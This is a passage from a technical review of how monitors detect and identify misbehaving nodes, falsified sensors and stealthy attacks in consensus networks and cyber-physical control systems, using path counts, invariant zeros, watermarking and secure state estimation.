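Noise may hide a signal this small. Suppose each report carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the observer knows from a long record of healthy operation what the relays normally report. If $a$ shifts by 1, the sum of the two reports moves by 0.9, more than six standard deviations, so the observer detects the error immediately. To identify the node, it needs the difference $m-n$, which errors at $b$ do not affect. That difference moves by only 0.1, less than its standard deviation of 0.14.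 Because the shift persists, the observer can average several reports to reduce the noise.

| Weight of $m$ on $a$ (other weights 0.5) | Change in $m-n$ when $a$ shifts by 1 | In standard deviations | Reports to average for 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 18 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0 (no link) | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The graph is the same in the first three rows. Ramos and colleagues call this a limitation of the structural approach, which gives qualitative answers but no magnitudes.

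This kind of cancellation also occurs in consensus networks. Pasqualetti and colleagues give an example with eight nodes in which nodes 1 and 2 misbehave and node 6 observes. The errors travel through nodes 8 and 3, which both feed nodes 4 and 7, and these weight each input from 8 and 3 by 1/4. If the network starts at zero and node 2's error is always minus node 1's, the errors cancel at nodes 4 and 7, and node 6 receives only zeros.

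Node 6 receives the values of nodes 5 and 7, and the graph contains two disjoint paths to those nodes, 1–8–7 and 2–3–4–5, so almost any change to the weights removes the problem. But a modest change does not make the errors easy to detect. If node 4 puts a weight of 0.3 on node 3 and 0.2 on node 8, a single pair of errors of +1 and −1 first reaches node 6 four steps later, as a change of 0.008 in node 5's value.

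Both cancellations come from equal weights, which are a natural choice for a designer because they give the plain mean of a node's neighbours. A result that holds for "almost all values" of the weights can therefore fail when the designer deliberately picks round, symmetric numbers.

### Conditions that can be read off the graph

**Observability.** Pirani and colleagues give two conditions under which the observer can recover the starting state of a healthy network for almost all weights. Every state must have a path to some measurement, and a set of cycles and paths that share no vertices, with each path ending at a measurement, must cover all the states. If every node puts some weight on its own value, each node is a cycle by itself, so the second condition always holds.

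Observability is weaker than being able to separate errors. With the single relay, suppose that $a$ multiplies its value by 0.9 at every step and $b$ by 0.5. The two contributions to $m$ fade at different rates, so the observer can work out both starting values. It still cannot separate errors, because an error at $b$ can follow any time course, including the one that $a$'s error would have produced. (If both nodes keep their values unchanged, as in the original example, even the starting values are lost, since the two self-weights are equal.)

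A system is left-invertible if, from a known starting state, different errors at the $q$ misbehaving nodes always produce different measurements. This holds for almost all weights if the network has a linking of size $q$ (that is, $q$ paths that share no nodes) from those nodes to the measurements. If there is no such linking, it fails for every choice of weights.

**Invariant zeros.** Each zero stands for a hidden motion that a misbehaving node can exploit when the observer does not know the starting state. When there are as many measurements as errors and the system is generically left-invertible, Commault and colleagues count the zeros as

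$$n-(\text{fewest state vertices in a linking that includes every error}).$$

When errors at $a$ and $b$ reach the observer through two relays, the linking uses all four states, so the system has $4-4=0$ zeros. If the relays are trustworthy, the observer can identify whichever of the two nodes misbehaves, regardless of its errors or the starting values.

If the suspected nodes are $a$ and the relay $m$, the paths are $a\to n$ and $m$ itself. They use three states and leave out $b$, so there is one zero, which corresponds to a constant error that $m$ adds from the first update on. The observer cannot even detect this error, because some pair of starting values for $a$ and $b$ can always explain two constant reports.

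The same count explains the result for the ring of four nodes. For errors at nodes 2 and 4, measured only through those nodes' own reports, the shortest linking uses two states and leaves two zeros, one for node 1 and one for node 3. Node 1 has access to its own value, which removes the first zero. The second zero equals the weight node 3 gives its own value. When that weight is one third, the zero produces the error that shrank to a third of its size at each step and that node 1 could not attribute to either neighbour.

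When there are more measurements than errors, Commault and colleagues split the system into parts and count the zeros in each. The connectivity bounds use a simpler sufficient condition from Pasqualetti and colleagues, who show that if the number of misbehaving nodes is less than the network's connectivity, the system has no zeros for almost all weights.

**Detection and identification.** Commault, Dion and others were applying structured systems to fault diagnosis by 2000. The rank theorem lets us express the requirements for a bank of residuals as path counts. Let $D$ be the set of disturbances that must not affect any residual, such as wind or an unmetered load, and let $\ell(D)$ be the size of the largest linking from $D$ to the measurements. The conditions below assume that the effect of any error in the initial estimate has died out.

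| Goal | Largest linking required, for almost all weights |
|---|---|
| Detect an error at node $i$ | From $i$ and $D$ together: $\ell(D)+1$ |
| Identify one misbehaving node at a time | From every pair of suspects and $D$ together: $\ell(D)+2$ |
| Separate errors at all $q$ suspects at once | From all suspects and $D$ together: $\ell(D)+q$ |

In the ring, node 1 has three suspects, nodes 2, 3 and 4, and there are no disturbances. Any two suspects have disjoint paths to node 1's measurements. Nodes 2 and 3, for example, can use the report of node 2 and the route 3–4. The three suspects together do not have disjoint paths, because every path from node 3 passes through node 2 or node 4, where the other paths start. The earlier findings for equal weights therefore extend to other weights. A bank for one misbehaving node at a time works for almost all weights, and no choice of weights allows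 a dedicated bank.

An engineer cannot fix a failed path count by retuning the weights and has to add a link or a sensor instead. Even if the count passes, the engineer still has to check the actual weights, for instance with the rank test for a known system.

Finding the largest linking takes time that grows only polynomially with the number of vertices. Pirani and colleagues mention the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm, which treats the paths as flows through pipes. Commault and colleagues reduce the zero counts to standard assignment problems. Checking all pairs of 100 suspects means solving 4,950 such problems.

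The graph needs more detail when nodes have internal states. *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) studies networks of identical subsystems in which links fail. It compares the shortest distance from the failed links to a sensor with the number of subsystems a signal can pass through before it vanishes. That number may be finite, because the state through which a signal enters a subsystem need not affect the state through which it leaves. A failure too far from every sensor then does not affect any sensor's readings, even though the diagram shows a path to one.

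### Why weights that sum to one do not spoil the result

Ramos and colleagues stress that generic results assume independent coefficients. In a consensus network each row of $A$ must sum to one, so the other weights in a row determine the last one. Consensus networks therefore form a measure-zero subset of the space of all weights, and the exceptions to a generic result might include all of them.

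Some constraints do have this effect. If both relays had to use the same pair of weights, the determinant would be zero in every case. Requiring each relay's weights to sum to one is harmless. With weights $p$ and $1-p$ at one relay and $q$ and $1-q$ at the other, the determinant is $p-q$, which is zero only when the relays agree. (Lowering $m$'s weight on $a$ to 0.4 now raises its weight on $b$ to 0.6, so the errors +1 and −1 leave a signal of 0.2 instead of 0.1.)

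Pasqualetti and colleagues prove the general case when the number of misbehaving nodes is less than the connectivity. The exceptions are the zeros of a polynomial, which is either zero for every consensus network with the given wiring or non-zero for almost all of them. It is therefore enough to find one such network with no hidden motions, and they construct one.

1. Take non-negative weights $A$ without hidden motions. Almost any non-negative choice will do.
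2. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the largest eigenvalue $r$ of $A$ has an eigenvector $d$ whose entries are all positive. Put these entries on the diagonal of a matrix $D$.
3. Replace $A$ by $\bar A=r^{-1}D^{-1}AD$. Its rows sum to one, because $AD$ times a column of ones is $Ad=rd$, and multiplying by $r^{-1}D^{-1}$ turns that into a column of ones.

For example,

$$A=\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&2\end{bmatrix},\quad r=4,\quad d=\begin{bmatrix}2\\3\end{bmatrix}\quad\text{give}\quad \bar A=\begin{bmatrix}0.25&0.75\\0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}.$$

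Step 3 only changes the unit of each node's value and rescales growth over time. If $x(t)$ is a motion of the old network, then $r^{-t}D^{-1}x(t)$ is a motion of the new one, and a node's value is zero in one exactly when it is zero in the other. Since the old network has no hidden motion, the new one has none either.

### From almost all values to all values

Jia and colleagues look for a condition that holds for every system in the family, which a designer needs if no exceptions are acceptable. They mark each coefficient as zero, non-zero, or unknown (it may be either), and ask when a single observer can give every fault its own independent direction in the residual, for all systems that fit the pattern.

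Their test uses the first effect of each fault on the measurements, the same vectors as in the rank test for a known system, but with these three symbols in place of numbers. In plain terms, it runs like this:

1. Find a measurement that certainly registers one of the remaining faults and certainly does not register any of the others.
2. Cross that fault off.
3. Repeat. If every fault gets crossed off, the observer exists for every member of the family.

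When both relays receive from both nodes, the test cannot start, because each relay registers both faults. The test is correct to fail here, since weights of 0.5 make the determinant zero. If the link from $a$ to $m$ is removed, $m$ registers only $b$, so $b$ is crossed off, and then $n$ registers only $a$. The determinant becomes the single product $-w_{mb}w_{na}$, which is non-zero whenever the links exist. The result then holds for all non-zero weights instead of almost all, because there is no longer a second route to cancel the first. In a larger network, removing a link could also lower the connectivity, and with it the number of misbehaving nodes that an observer can identify.

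The test can also fail when the observer does exist for every member. In a counterexample by Jia and colleagues, fault 1 acts on state 1 with weight $g$, and fault 2 acts on states 1 and 2 with weights $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first measurement reads the two states with weights $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the second reads only state 1, with weight $s_3$. All six weights are non-zero, and the first effects form the matrix

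$$\begin{bmatrix}g\,s_1 & h_1s_1+h_2s_2\\ g\,s_3 & h_1s_3\end{bmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $-g\,h_2\,s_2\,s_3$. This is never zero, so the faults are always separable. But the test sees a sum in the top right corner that might be anything and three other entries that are non-zero. It does not know that $h_1$, for instance, occurs in two places, so it has to allow for a matrix of four ones, in which the faults look identical.

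Shali, van Waarde and colleagues (2020), in *Properties of pattern matrices with applications to structured systems*, show that adding two patterns loses no information, because every matrix that fits the sum of the patterns is the sum of two matrices that fit the originals. Multiplying patterns can lose information. For example, a column of two non-zero numbers times a row of two non-zero numbers always gives a matrix of rank one, but the product pattern specifies only that all four entries are non-zero, and most such matrices have rank two. The paper also uses this arithmetic to study when an observer can recover both the state and the unknown inputs for every system in a family.

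When Jia and colleagues wrote, finding a condition that is both necessary and sufficient was still an open problem. The necessary condition they prove requires only that each fault have a path to some measurement, which is far weaker than passing the crossing-off test. They leave open when the observers are also stable, which the rank test for a known system does not ensure either, and what happens when coefficients depend on one another, as consensus weights do. No rescaling argument settles the question of dependent coefficients here, because finding one good network does not show that the others are good.

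### Where to put the sensors

The path counts also show where another sensor would help. By Menger's theorem, if the largest linking from the suspects has size $s$, then some $s$ vertices block every path from the suspects to the measurements. A new sensor helps only if the suspects can reach it without passing through any of these vertices. With one relay, the blocking vertex is $m$, so a sensor downstream of $m$ does not help, but one on $a$ or $b$, or on a second relay, lets the observer tell $a$ from $b$. In the ring, a sensor on node 3 gives the third disjoint path, so a dedicated bank becomes possible for almost all weights.

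Checking a proposed set of sensors is quick, but there may be very many sets to check. There are about 17 trillion ways to place 10 sensors on 100 nodes. How hard it is to find the best set depends on the goal and on where sensors may go.

Without disturbances, a greedy rule finds the cheapest set of sensor sites that separates all $q$ suspects at once. The rule considers the possible sites from cheapest to most expensive, keeps a site only if it enlarges the largest linking, and stops when the linking reaches size $q$. It is optimal because the sets of sites that disjoint paths from the suspects can reach form a matroid, a structure in which taking the cheapest useful site at each step gives the lowest total cost. The resulting set has $q$ sensors, one for each suspect.

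Detection can need far fewer sensors. If sensors can go on any node, one is enough in each group of mutually reachable nodes that no arrow leaves, since every node has a path to such a group. In a connected network with two-way links, one sensor anywhere can detect a single misbehaving node if the starting state is known and the weights are not exceptional.

The problem becomes hard when only certain sites are available and each is downstream of only some suspects. Choosing the fewest sites so that every suspect can reach at least one is then the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. As Ramos and colleagues explain, every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can be converted into an NP-hard problem. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would therefore solve all of those problems quickly, and nobody has found one. An approximate method is to repeatedly choose the site that covers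 the most suspects not yet covered. For 100 suspects, this uses at most about 5.2 times the minimum number of sites.

None of these rules account for signal strength. In the two-relay network with all weights at 0.5, a direct sensor on $a$ and a third relay that listens to both nodes each satisfy the same path-count rule. The third relay adds nothing if it also uses equal weights. With the same noise standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 1 at $a$ shifts the direct sensor's reading by ten standard deviations.

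## Which attacks leave no trace in any monitor?

More sensors and unequal weights can strengthen a weak signal, but some errors produce no signal, as when nodes 2 and 4 of the ring colluded to shift the agreed value. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) characterises all errors that produce no signal, whatever the observer's design. In the paper, a monitor is an observer with a decision rule, and an attack is an error that an adversary chooses.

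Their attacker knows every coefficient and the whole state at all times, and can falsify sensor readings as well as node updates. The model therefore gains a term:

$$x(t+1)=A\,x(t)+B\,u(t),\qquad y(t)=C\,x(t)+D\,u(t).$$

The columns of $D$ mark the falsified sensors, just as the columns of $B$ mark the misbehaving nodes.

An attack is undetectable if a healthy network could have produced the same measurements, which happens exactly when the attack excites only the zero dynamics. No monitor can detect such an attack, because any fixed procedure gives the same result on identical measurements.

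The rule for unidentifiable attacks also holds when components include sensors as well as nodes, provided that the alternative set of misbehaving components is no larger than the real one. Some set of $k$ components is unidentifiable if and only if some set of at most $2k$ components is undetectable.

### Invariant zeros

To find the hidden motions, suppose that the error and the state both change by the same factor $\lambda$ at every step, so that $u(t)=\lambda^t g$ and $x(t)=\lambda^t x_0$. Substituting these into the model with $y(t)=0$ gives

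$$\begin{bmatrix}\lambda I-A & -B\\ C & D\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}x_0\\ g\end{bmatrix}=0 .$$

The matrix on the left is the system pencil. An invariant zero is a number $\lambda$ for which this equation has a solution with $x_0\neq 0$. A set of components can carry out an undetectable attack exactly when its pencil has an invariant zero.

For errors at nodes 2 and 4 of the ring, the bottom rows require nodes 1, 2 and 4 to stay at zero. The row for node 3 then gives $\lambda=\tfrac13$, the factor by which the ring's unidentifiable input shrank at each step.

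### Why the size of the zero matters

During an undetectable attack, the true state differs from the state inferred from the measurements by $\lambda^t x_0$. If $|\lambda|<1$, the zero $\lambda$ is stable and the difference decays. If $|\lambda|>1$, the difference grows without limit while the measurements look normal.

The equation also requires a hidden difference $x_0$ in the starting state, but an observer that has been running for some time already knows the state. A large mismatch at the start can therefore reveal the attack, as Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*. If the system has an unstable zero, the attacker can start with a tiny mismatch.

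Suppose the observer measures node $a$ but not node $b$, and

$$x_a(t+1)=-0.2\,x_a+0.8\,x_b+u,\qquad x_b(t+1)=-0.6\,x_a+1.2\,x_b .$$

Node $b$ would run away if left alone, but node $a$ holds it back, and without errors both return to zero. The system has one zero, 1.2. Both nodes are at rest when node $a$ begins to add the errors $-0.008\times1.2^t$:

| Step | Node $a$ (measured) | Node $b$ (not measured) |
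|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.008 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.0002 | 0.06 |
| 20 | below 0.00001 in size | 0.38 |
| 30 | below 0.00001 in size | 2.4 |
| 40 | below 0.00001 in size | 14.7 |

With measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1, no threshold would flag node $a$. The attack can continue until the required errors exceed what node $a$ can physically produce.

Now suppose that node $b$'s weight on its own value is 0.8, so the zero is stable. To displace node $b$ by 1, the attacker needs a first error of about 1.2, which appears immediately in node $a$'s reading.

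An attack can still do harm when the zero is stable. On the ring, the hidden difference vanished, but the value the nodes agreed on stayed wrong, and only the observer's knowledge of plausible starting values limited the damage.

Adding or moving a sensor changes $C$ and therefore the zeros. Pasqualetti and colleagues give an example with three generators and six buses, in which the attacker alters the loads at two buses. If the monitor reads the angle and frequency of generator 1, there are no two disjoint paths from the altered loads to the measurements. The attacker can then drive generators 2 and 3 unstable while generator 1 appears normal. If the monitor reads the voltage angle at bus 6 instead of generator 1's frequency, there are two disjoint paths. The remaining zeros, $-1.69\pm1.81i$ and $-0.81\pm0.23i$, have negative real parts, which makes them stable in this continuous-time model,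 so any motion that is still hidden dies out.

### Static, dynamic and active monitors

A static monitor uses only $C$ and checks whether simultaneous measurements fit some state. The bad-data detector used in power grids works this way. It cannot detect a misbehaving node, because the node's error changes the state and the measurements still fit the new state. It also misses falsified readings whenever the error added to them equals $Cx'$ for some vector $x'$.

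A dynamic monitor also knows $A$ and checks how the measurements change over time. Pasqualetti and colleagues compare it with a static monitor on a standard test grid with 14 buses, whose sensors measure the power at every bus, the flow on every line and one generator's rotor angle. Falsifying four power readings can be enough to deceive the static monitor. If the angle reading is trustworthy, the dynamic monitor detects falsification of any number of the other readings, because the angle over time determines the state of the whole grid and therefore what every other sensor should read. The example has no noise, though, and reconstructing the state of a whole grid from one noisy angle would be much less reliable.

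An active monitor also injects a test signal $w$ that the attacker does not know. Since the system is linear, the measurements split into two parts:

$$y(x_1+x_2,\,u,\,w,\,t)=y(x_1,u,0,t)+y(x_2,0,w,t).$$

The response to the test signal is the same with or without the attack, so an attack that is undetectable without the signal is also undetectable with it, even if the attacker does not know $w$. An active monitor is therefore no better than a dynamic one against a worst-case attacker.

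### What an attacker must know and control

Few attackers have the powers these results assume. Teixeira and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows about the system, which signals they can read and which they can alter. The table applies this scheme to four well-known classes of attack.

| Attack | Must know | Must read | Must alter | What removes the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
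| False data injection against a static estimator | $C$ | nothing | enough sensors for the false readings to fit some state | a dynamic monitor with a trusted sensor |
| Replay | nothing about the model | the sensors he will overwrite | the same sensors, and the plant itself | a watermark, or authentication that rejects old messages |
| Zero dynamics | $A$, $B$ and $C$ | nothing | actuators | a sensor that removes unstable zeros, a changed model, or a trusted reading of the actuator's input |
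| Covert | the full model | sensor and actuator signals | actuators and every sensor they affect | one trusted sensor that the attack affects, or a changed model |

In a covert attack, the attacker manipulates the plant and subtracts the effect from the sensor readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues describe it as a replay attack with feedback. One sensor that the attacker cannot falsify is enough to expose the attack if the manipulation affects what that sensor measures.

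Authentication, which lets the receiver verify who sent a message and that nobody changed it, can supply such a sensor. Each message must include a time or sequence number, or an old message would still pass the check. Authentication does not protect against insiders. As an example, Pasqualetti and colleagues cite a 2000 attack by an authorised person in Maroochy Shire, Australia. According to *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012), the attacker took control of sewage valves and released a million litres of sewage.

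Changing the model works as a defence because the attacker calculates his errors from the old coefficients. Pirani and colleagues list two versions, model randomization and moving target defence, among the ways to prevent attacks. The change has to be large enough for the attacker's mistake to stand out from the noise. Suppose node 3 in the ring raises its weight on its own value from $\tfrac13$ to 0.4, while nodes 2 and 4 continue the attack designed for $\tfrac13$, with first errors of −1. The mistake first appears in their second reports as a difference of 0.07, which noise of standard deviation 0.1 would hide.

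An attacker with only an approximate model of a nonlinear plant may also be able to launch attacks that barely change its output. Behnia, Talebi and Abdollahi (2025) study such attacks in *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior*. Their detector feeds the plant's output to a simulated plant and controller and compares the simulated command with the input that the real plant receives. In effect, this requires a sensor at the actuator whose reading the attacker cannot falsify. They support the method with a proof that assumes bounds on the system's functions and with simulations of a four-tank system.

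Bias injection leaves a trace, but it stays below the alarm threshold. The attacker slowly introduces a constant error, and Teixeira and colleagues show that this requires knowing only the steady-state gains of the system and the detector. If every error that moves the state also moves the residual, the farthest the attacker can move the state without raising an alarm is proportional to the threshold, so doubling the threshold to reduce false alarms also doubles that distance.

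### Why watermarks work against replay

In a replay attack, the attacker records sensor readings during normal operation and later plays them back while interfering with the plant. According to Teixeira and colleagues, one mode of the Stuxnet malware, which targeted industrial control systems, worked this way. If the plant runs at a constant setting, the recording is a valid record of normal operation, so no passive monitor can detect the attack.

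A defender can detect replayed measurements by adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to the command. Real measurements respond to the watermark's current values, while replayed ones contain the response to old values. The success of this active monitor seems to contradict the result that test signals do not improve detection.

The two results concern different attackers. The theorem covers an attacker who adds errors to the measurements, which leaves the response to the watermark intact. Replay overwrites the measurements and so removes that response. An attacker with an exact model can preserve the response by switching to a covert attack, in which he subtracts only the effect of his own interference. Pasqualetti and colleagues conclude that replay is not a worst-case attack. The watermark is still useful because it forces an attacker who could otherwise have used replay without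 a model to obtain an accurate one.

The drawback of a watermark is that it disturbs the plant. In the scalar example with the Kalman filter and a threshold of three standard deviations, adding a random watermark to an otherwise constant command has the following effects.

| Variance of watermark | Variance of the plant's state | Alarm rate per sample during replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.27% |
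| 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.7% |
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 3.4% |
| 0.48 | 0.82 | 18% |

Without a watermark, the alarm rate during a replay attack equals the false-alarm rate. A watermark that nearly doubles the variance of the state produces an alarm about every 30 samples.

Research on watermarks tries to improve the trade-off between detecting replay attacks and preserving control performance. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) compares several designs in a simulated process. An optimised watermark detected replay more often than a randomly chosen one for the same loss of performance, and optimising the controller together with the watermark improved detection further. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) address the case where the defender does not know the plant's parameters. Their algorithm estimates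 the parameters during operation, and they prove that the watermark converges to the optimal one. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the added noise with feedback of the estimated state after a random delay. The paper claims only that this "holds promise" of outperforming conventional watermarks.

### Recovering the state when sensors lie

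An attacker who can falsify only sensor readings has less power, because false readings do not affect the network's dynamics unless a controller acts on them. The observer may therefore be able to recover the true state as well as detect the attack. Fawzi and colleagues assume that the attacker controls up to $s$ of the $p$ sensors, always the same ones, and can make them report anything. They prove that the observer can recover the state if and only if every non-zero starting state affects the readings of more than $2s$ sensors over time.

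Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) state in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that a system's state is recoverable despite $s$ corrupted sensors exactly when the system stays observable after the removal of *any* $2s$ sensors. They call such a system $2s$-sparse observable.

The proof subtracts one explanation of the record from another, as for malicious nodes. If two different states can each explain the same record with at most $s$ false sensors, their difference is a non-zero motion that appears in at most $2s$ sensors. Removing those sensors makes the motion invisible, so the system is not $2s$-sparse observable. Conversely, if some non-zero motion appears in at most $2s$ sensors, the attacker can falsify half of them so that the record fits two states that differ by that motion, and the observer cannot tell which half is false.

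The ring with one outside sensor per node fails the test for $s=1$. If the nodes start at 0, 1, 0 and −1, nodes 1 and 3 stay at zero while the values of nodes 2 and 4 shrink to a third at each step, so this motion appears in only two sensors. If sensor 2 reads 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on while the other three read zero, either the network is at rest and sensor 2's readings are false, or the network is moving and sensor 4's readings are false.

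The symmetry of the weights causes the problem. If nodes 1 and 2 each put half the weight on their own value and a quarter on each neighbour, and nodes 3 and 4 keep equal weights, any two sensors are enough to determine the state. The observer can then tolerate one corrupted sensor. The nodes still reach agreement, but on a weighted mean.

Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all systems an observer can tolerate up to $\lceil p/2-1\rceil$ corrupted sensors, the largest integer below half the number of sensors $p$. Reaching this limit takes time. A single reading from each node of the ring contains no redundancy, so the observer must use the dynamics to check readings from different times against each other. After $n$ steps, further measurements do not raise the limit.

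A designer can also reach the limit through feedback. Fawzi and colleagues describe a system in which a local controller reads the sensors over a secure wire, while a remote supervisor receives the same readings over a vulnerable radio link. If the plant is controllable, the designer can choose local feedback that makes the supervisor's tolerance as large as possible, and can still set how fast the plant responds almost freely.

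The condition resembles the requirement of connectivity $2k+1$ for identifying $k$ malicious nodes. Both arise because two explanations of the same data, each with $k$ corrupted nodes or sensors, can differ in $2k$ places, and both fail when half of the evidence is corrupted. Neither condition implies the other. A chain of five nodes has connectivity 1, so an observer at one end cannot identify even one malicious node. But with a sensor on every node and almost any weights, an outside observer can recover the chain's state even if two sensors are corrupted. Conversely, a complete network has the highest possible connectivity, but an outside observer with a single sensor cannot recover the state if that sensor is corrupted.

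The connectivity condition depends only on which nodes are linked, and its result holds for almost all choices of weights. Sparse observability gives an exact test for a system's particular numerical values, but it requires checking every set of $2s$ sensors.

Finding the corrupted sensors is also hard, because the best decoder must find the smallest set of sensors whose corruption could explain the record, which is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the discrepancies, a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The convex method can tolerate fewer corrupted sensors. If a motion appears in three sensors with sizes 5, 1 and 1, the exact search can still cope with one corrupted sensor, but the convex method can fail if it is the first, whose signal is larger than the other two combined. Shoukry and Tabuada use a gradient method that cut computing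 time by about a factor of ten in their simulations.

Noise makes exact recovery of the state impossible, but *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) still bases its detection algorithm on sparse observability. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the definition of sparse observability to nonlinear systems, requiring that any two different states remain distinguishable after any $s$ sensors are removed.

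### The security index of a component

The results so far apply to a whole system, but an operator who can protect only some components needs to know which are the most exposed. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (Milošević, Teixeira and colleagues, 2018) defines the security index $\delta(i)$ of an actuator $i$ as the smallest number of actuators and sensors, including $i$, that an attacker must control to use $i$ in a perfectly undetectable attack. An attack is perfectly undetectable if every measurement is the same as it would have been without the attack from the same starting state, so knowing the starting state doesn't help the observer. If no perfectly undetectable attack uses $i$, the index is infinite.

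The same definition applies to the nodes of the ring if node 1 is the observer and its measurements are secure. Node 1 can always detect errors at any two of nodes 2, 3 and 4, but errors at all three can cancel, which is why the ring cannot support a dedicated bank. Each of these three nodes therefore has an index of 3. Adding a secure sensor on node 3 makes all three indices infinite.

Milošević and colleagues compute the index of component $i$ by comparing the rank of the transfer matrix for a set of components with its rank after leaving out $i$. If the ranks are equal, the other components can cancel anything that $i$ does. The procedure tries single components, then pairs, and so on until it finds such a set. Adding a sensor never lowers an index. An unprotected sensor raises it by at most one, and a protected sensor can raise it further. Adding an actuator can lower an index because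 it gives the attacker another means of cancellation, so a spare actuator installed for safety may make the system easier to attack.

The index is less useful in large networks because computing it is NP-hard and small changes in the coefficients can alter it completely. In an example by Milošević and colleagues, an actuator influences a protected sensor through a single coefficient of 0.01, so its index is infinite. If that coefficient becomes zero, the index falls to 1.

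They therefore propose a robust index that depends only on the wiring and is quick to compute by solving a minimum-cut problem. This index is an upper bound on $\delta$, so a low value means that the actuator is exposed whatever the coefficients are, but a high value does not guarantee that it is safe with the actual coefficients. *Actuator Security Index for Structured Systems* (2020) also works from the pattern of coefficients and allows for protected sensors. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (2025) computes the index from recorded data.

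## How can the work be divided when no node knows the whole network?

The monitors described so far use a model of the entire network, which becomes impractical as the network grows. Every observer needs all the weights and must receive an updated copy whenever a node joins or an operator changes a setting. A central monitor also needs timely measurements from every part of the network. Computation is also a problem, mainly for identification, because detection needs only one filter.

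A centralised search for three corrupted components among 1,000 states and sensors runs 166 million filters, and spreading them over many computers doesn't reduce their number. In the companion to their 2012 paper on undetectable attacks, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard, because for a plant that never changes it is the same as the search for corrupted sensors described earlier, which is NP-hard.

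The convex shortcut, which minimises the errors' total size, works less well for misbehaving nodes than for falsified sensors. In an eight-node example by Pasqualetti and colleagues, the observer measures nodes 2, 4 and 7. Node 3 adds a constant error of 1, but its links to the measured nodes are extremely weak. Errors smaller than 1/3 at each of the measured nodes would produce the same readings. These errors total less than 1, so the shortcut wrongly identifies nodes 2, 4 and 7 as misbehaving.

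Distributed designs avoid these costs by restricting the errors they can handle, exchanging more messages or giving up on naming the culprit.

| Design | Each node or control centre knows | It sends | It computes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly coupled clusters | the weights in its cluster | only its usual value | residuals for sets of nodes in its cluster | names culprits in its cluster |
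| Cooperating control centres | its area's model and its links from neighbouring areas | predicted trajectories, many times over | one simulation of its area per round | detects an attack |
| Overlapping subsystems | its subsystem's model and bounds on the uncertainty | measurements that affect its neighbours | an estimator and a learned model of its neighbours' influence | detects a fault and may name its type |
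| Distributed unknown-input observers | the whole plant's dynamics and its own sensors | its estimate of the state | one observer | estimates the state |
| Two-hop checks | its neighbours' update rules | its value and the values it received | one check per neighbour | names misbehaving neighbours |
| Discarding extreme values | an upper limit on misbehaving nodes | only its usual value | a sort | agreement, with nobody named |

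### Clusters that barely influence each other

Pasqualetti and colleagues start from a consensus network made up of clusters with weak links between them. To get a separate model for each cluster, they delete every link between clusters and add its weight to the receiving node's weight on itself. The original matrix then splits into

$$A = A_d + \varepsilon\Delta ,$$

where $A_d$ contains one independent consensus network per cluster and $\varepsilon\Delta$ contains the coupling. With their scaling, $\varepsilon$ is the largest total weight that any node puts on nodes outside its cluster. Each node builds the residuals of Complete Identification for its own cluster and ignores $\varepsilon\Delta$.

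Ignoring the coupling leaves a small error in the residuals. Suppose the ring of four nodes is one cluster, and node 3 also puts a weight $\varepsilon$ on an outside node with value $x_o$, taking that weight from its own value. Then

$$x_3(t+1)=\tfrac13\,[x_2(t)+x_3(t)+x_4(t)]+\varepsilon\,[x_o(t)-x_3(t)].$$

Node 1 has only the ring's model, so it attributes the last term to an error at node 3. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the two values differ by 6, the apparent error is 0.06. A threshold has to be above such apparent errors and below the real ones.

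The theorem shows that identification works if every misbehaving node's error stays between $\varepsilon\alpha u_{\max}$ and $u_{\max}$ in size at every step, where $u_{\max}$ is the largest error allowed and $\alpha$ is a constant the designer can calculate from the residuals. The upper limit matters because a huge error in another cluster would spread through the weak links and look like a local error.

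In the example with three clusters, each cluster contains one misbehaving node, and the other nodes evaluate their residuals after five steps. They identify the misbehaving node in their own cluster if $\varepsilon \le 0.01$ and the errors lie between 0.1 and 3. The largest error is 30 times the smallest, so the theorem covers these values if $\alpha$ is at most about 3.3. With stronger coupling, a well-behaved node's residual can exceed a misbehaving node's.

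The local method needs much less computation. Suppose a network has 100 nodes in ten clusters of ten, with one faulty node in each cluster. Complete Identification on the whole network would have to consider $\binom{99}{11}$, or about 126 trillion, sets of nodes, and the network would need connectivity 11. With the local method, each node considers 36 sets, and each cluster needs connectivity 2. This does not contradict the earlier bounds, because the local method restricts the size of the errors.

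An attacker can exploit that restriction. A malicious node that adds 0.05 at every step stays below the minimum error in the example, but in an isolated ring of four it would still move the mean by 1.25 in 100 steps.

Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that identification also works only for a limited time, because the effect of the coupling eventually becomes too large to ignore. For example, a node in another cluster of four that adds 3 at every step raises that cluster's mean by 0.75 per step. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the leak into the ring exceeds 0.1, the smallest error in the example, after about 13 steps. Nodes therefore have to identify and exclude misbehaving nodes quickly. The method also takes the clusters as given, and Pasqualetti and colleagues leave finding them to future research.

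### Control centres that exchange predictions

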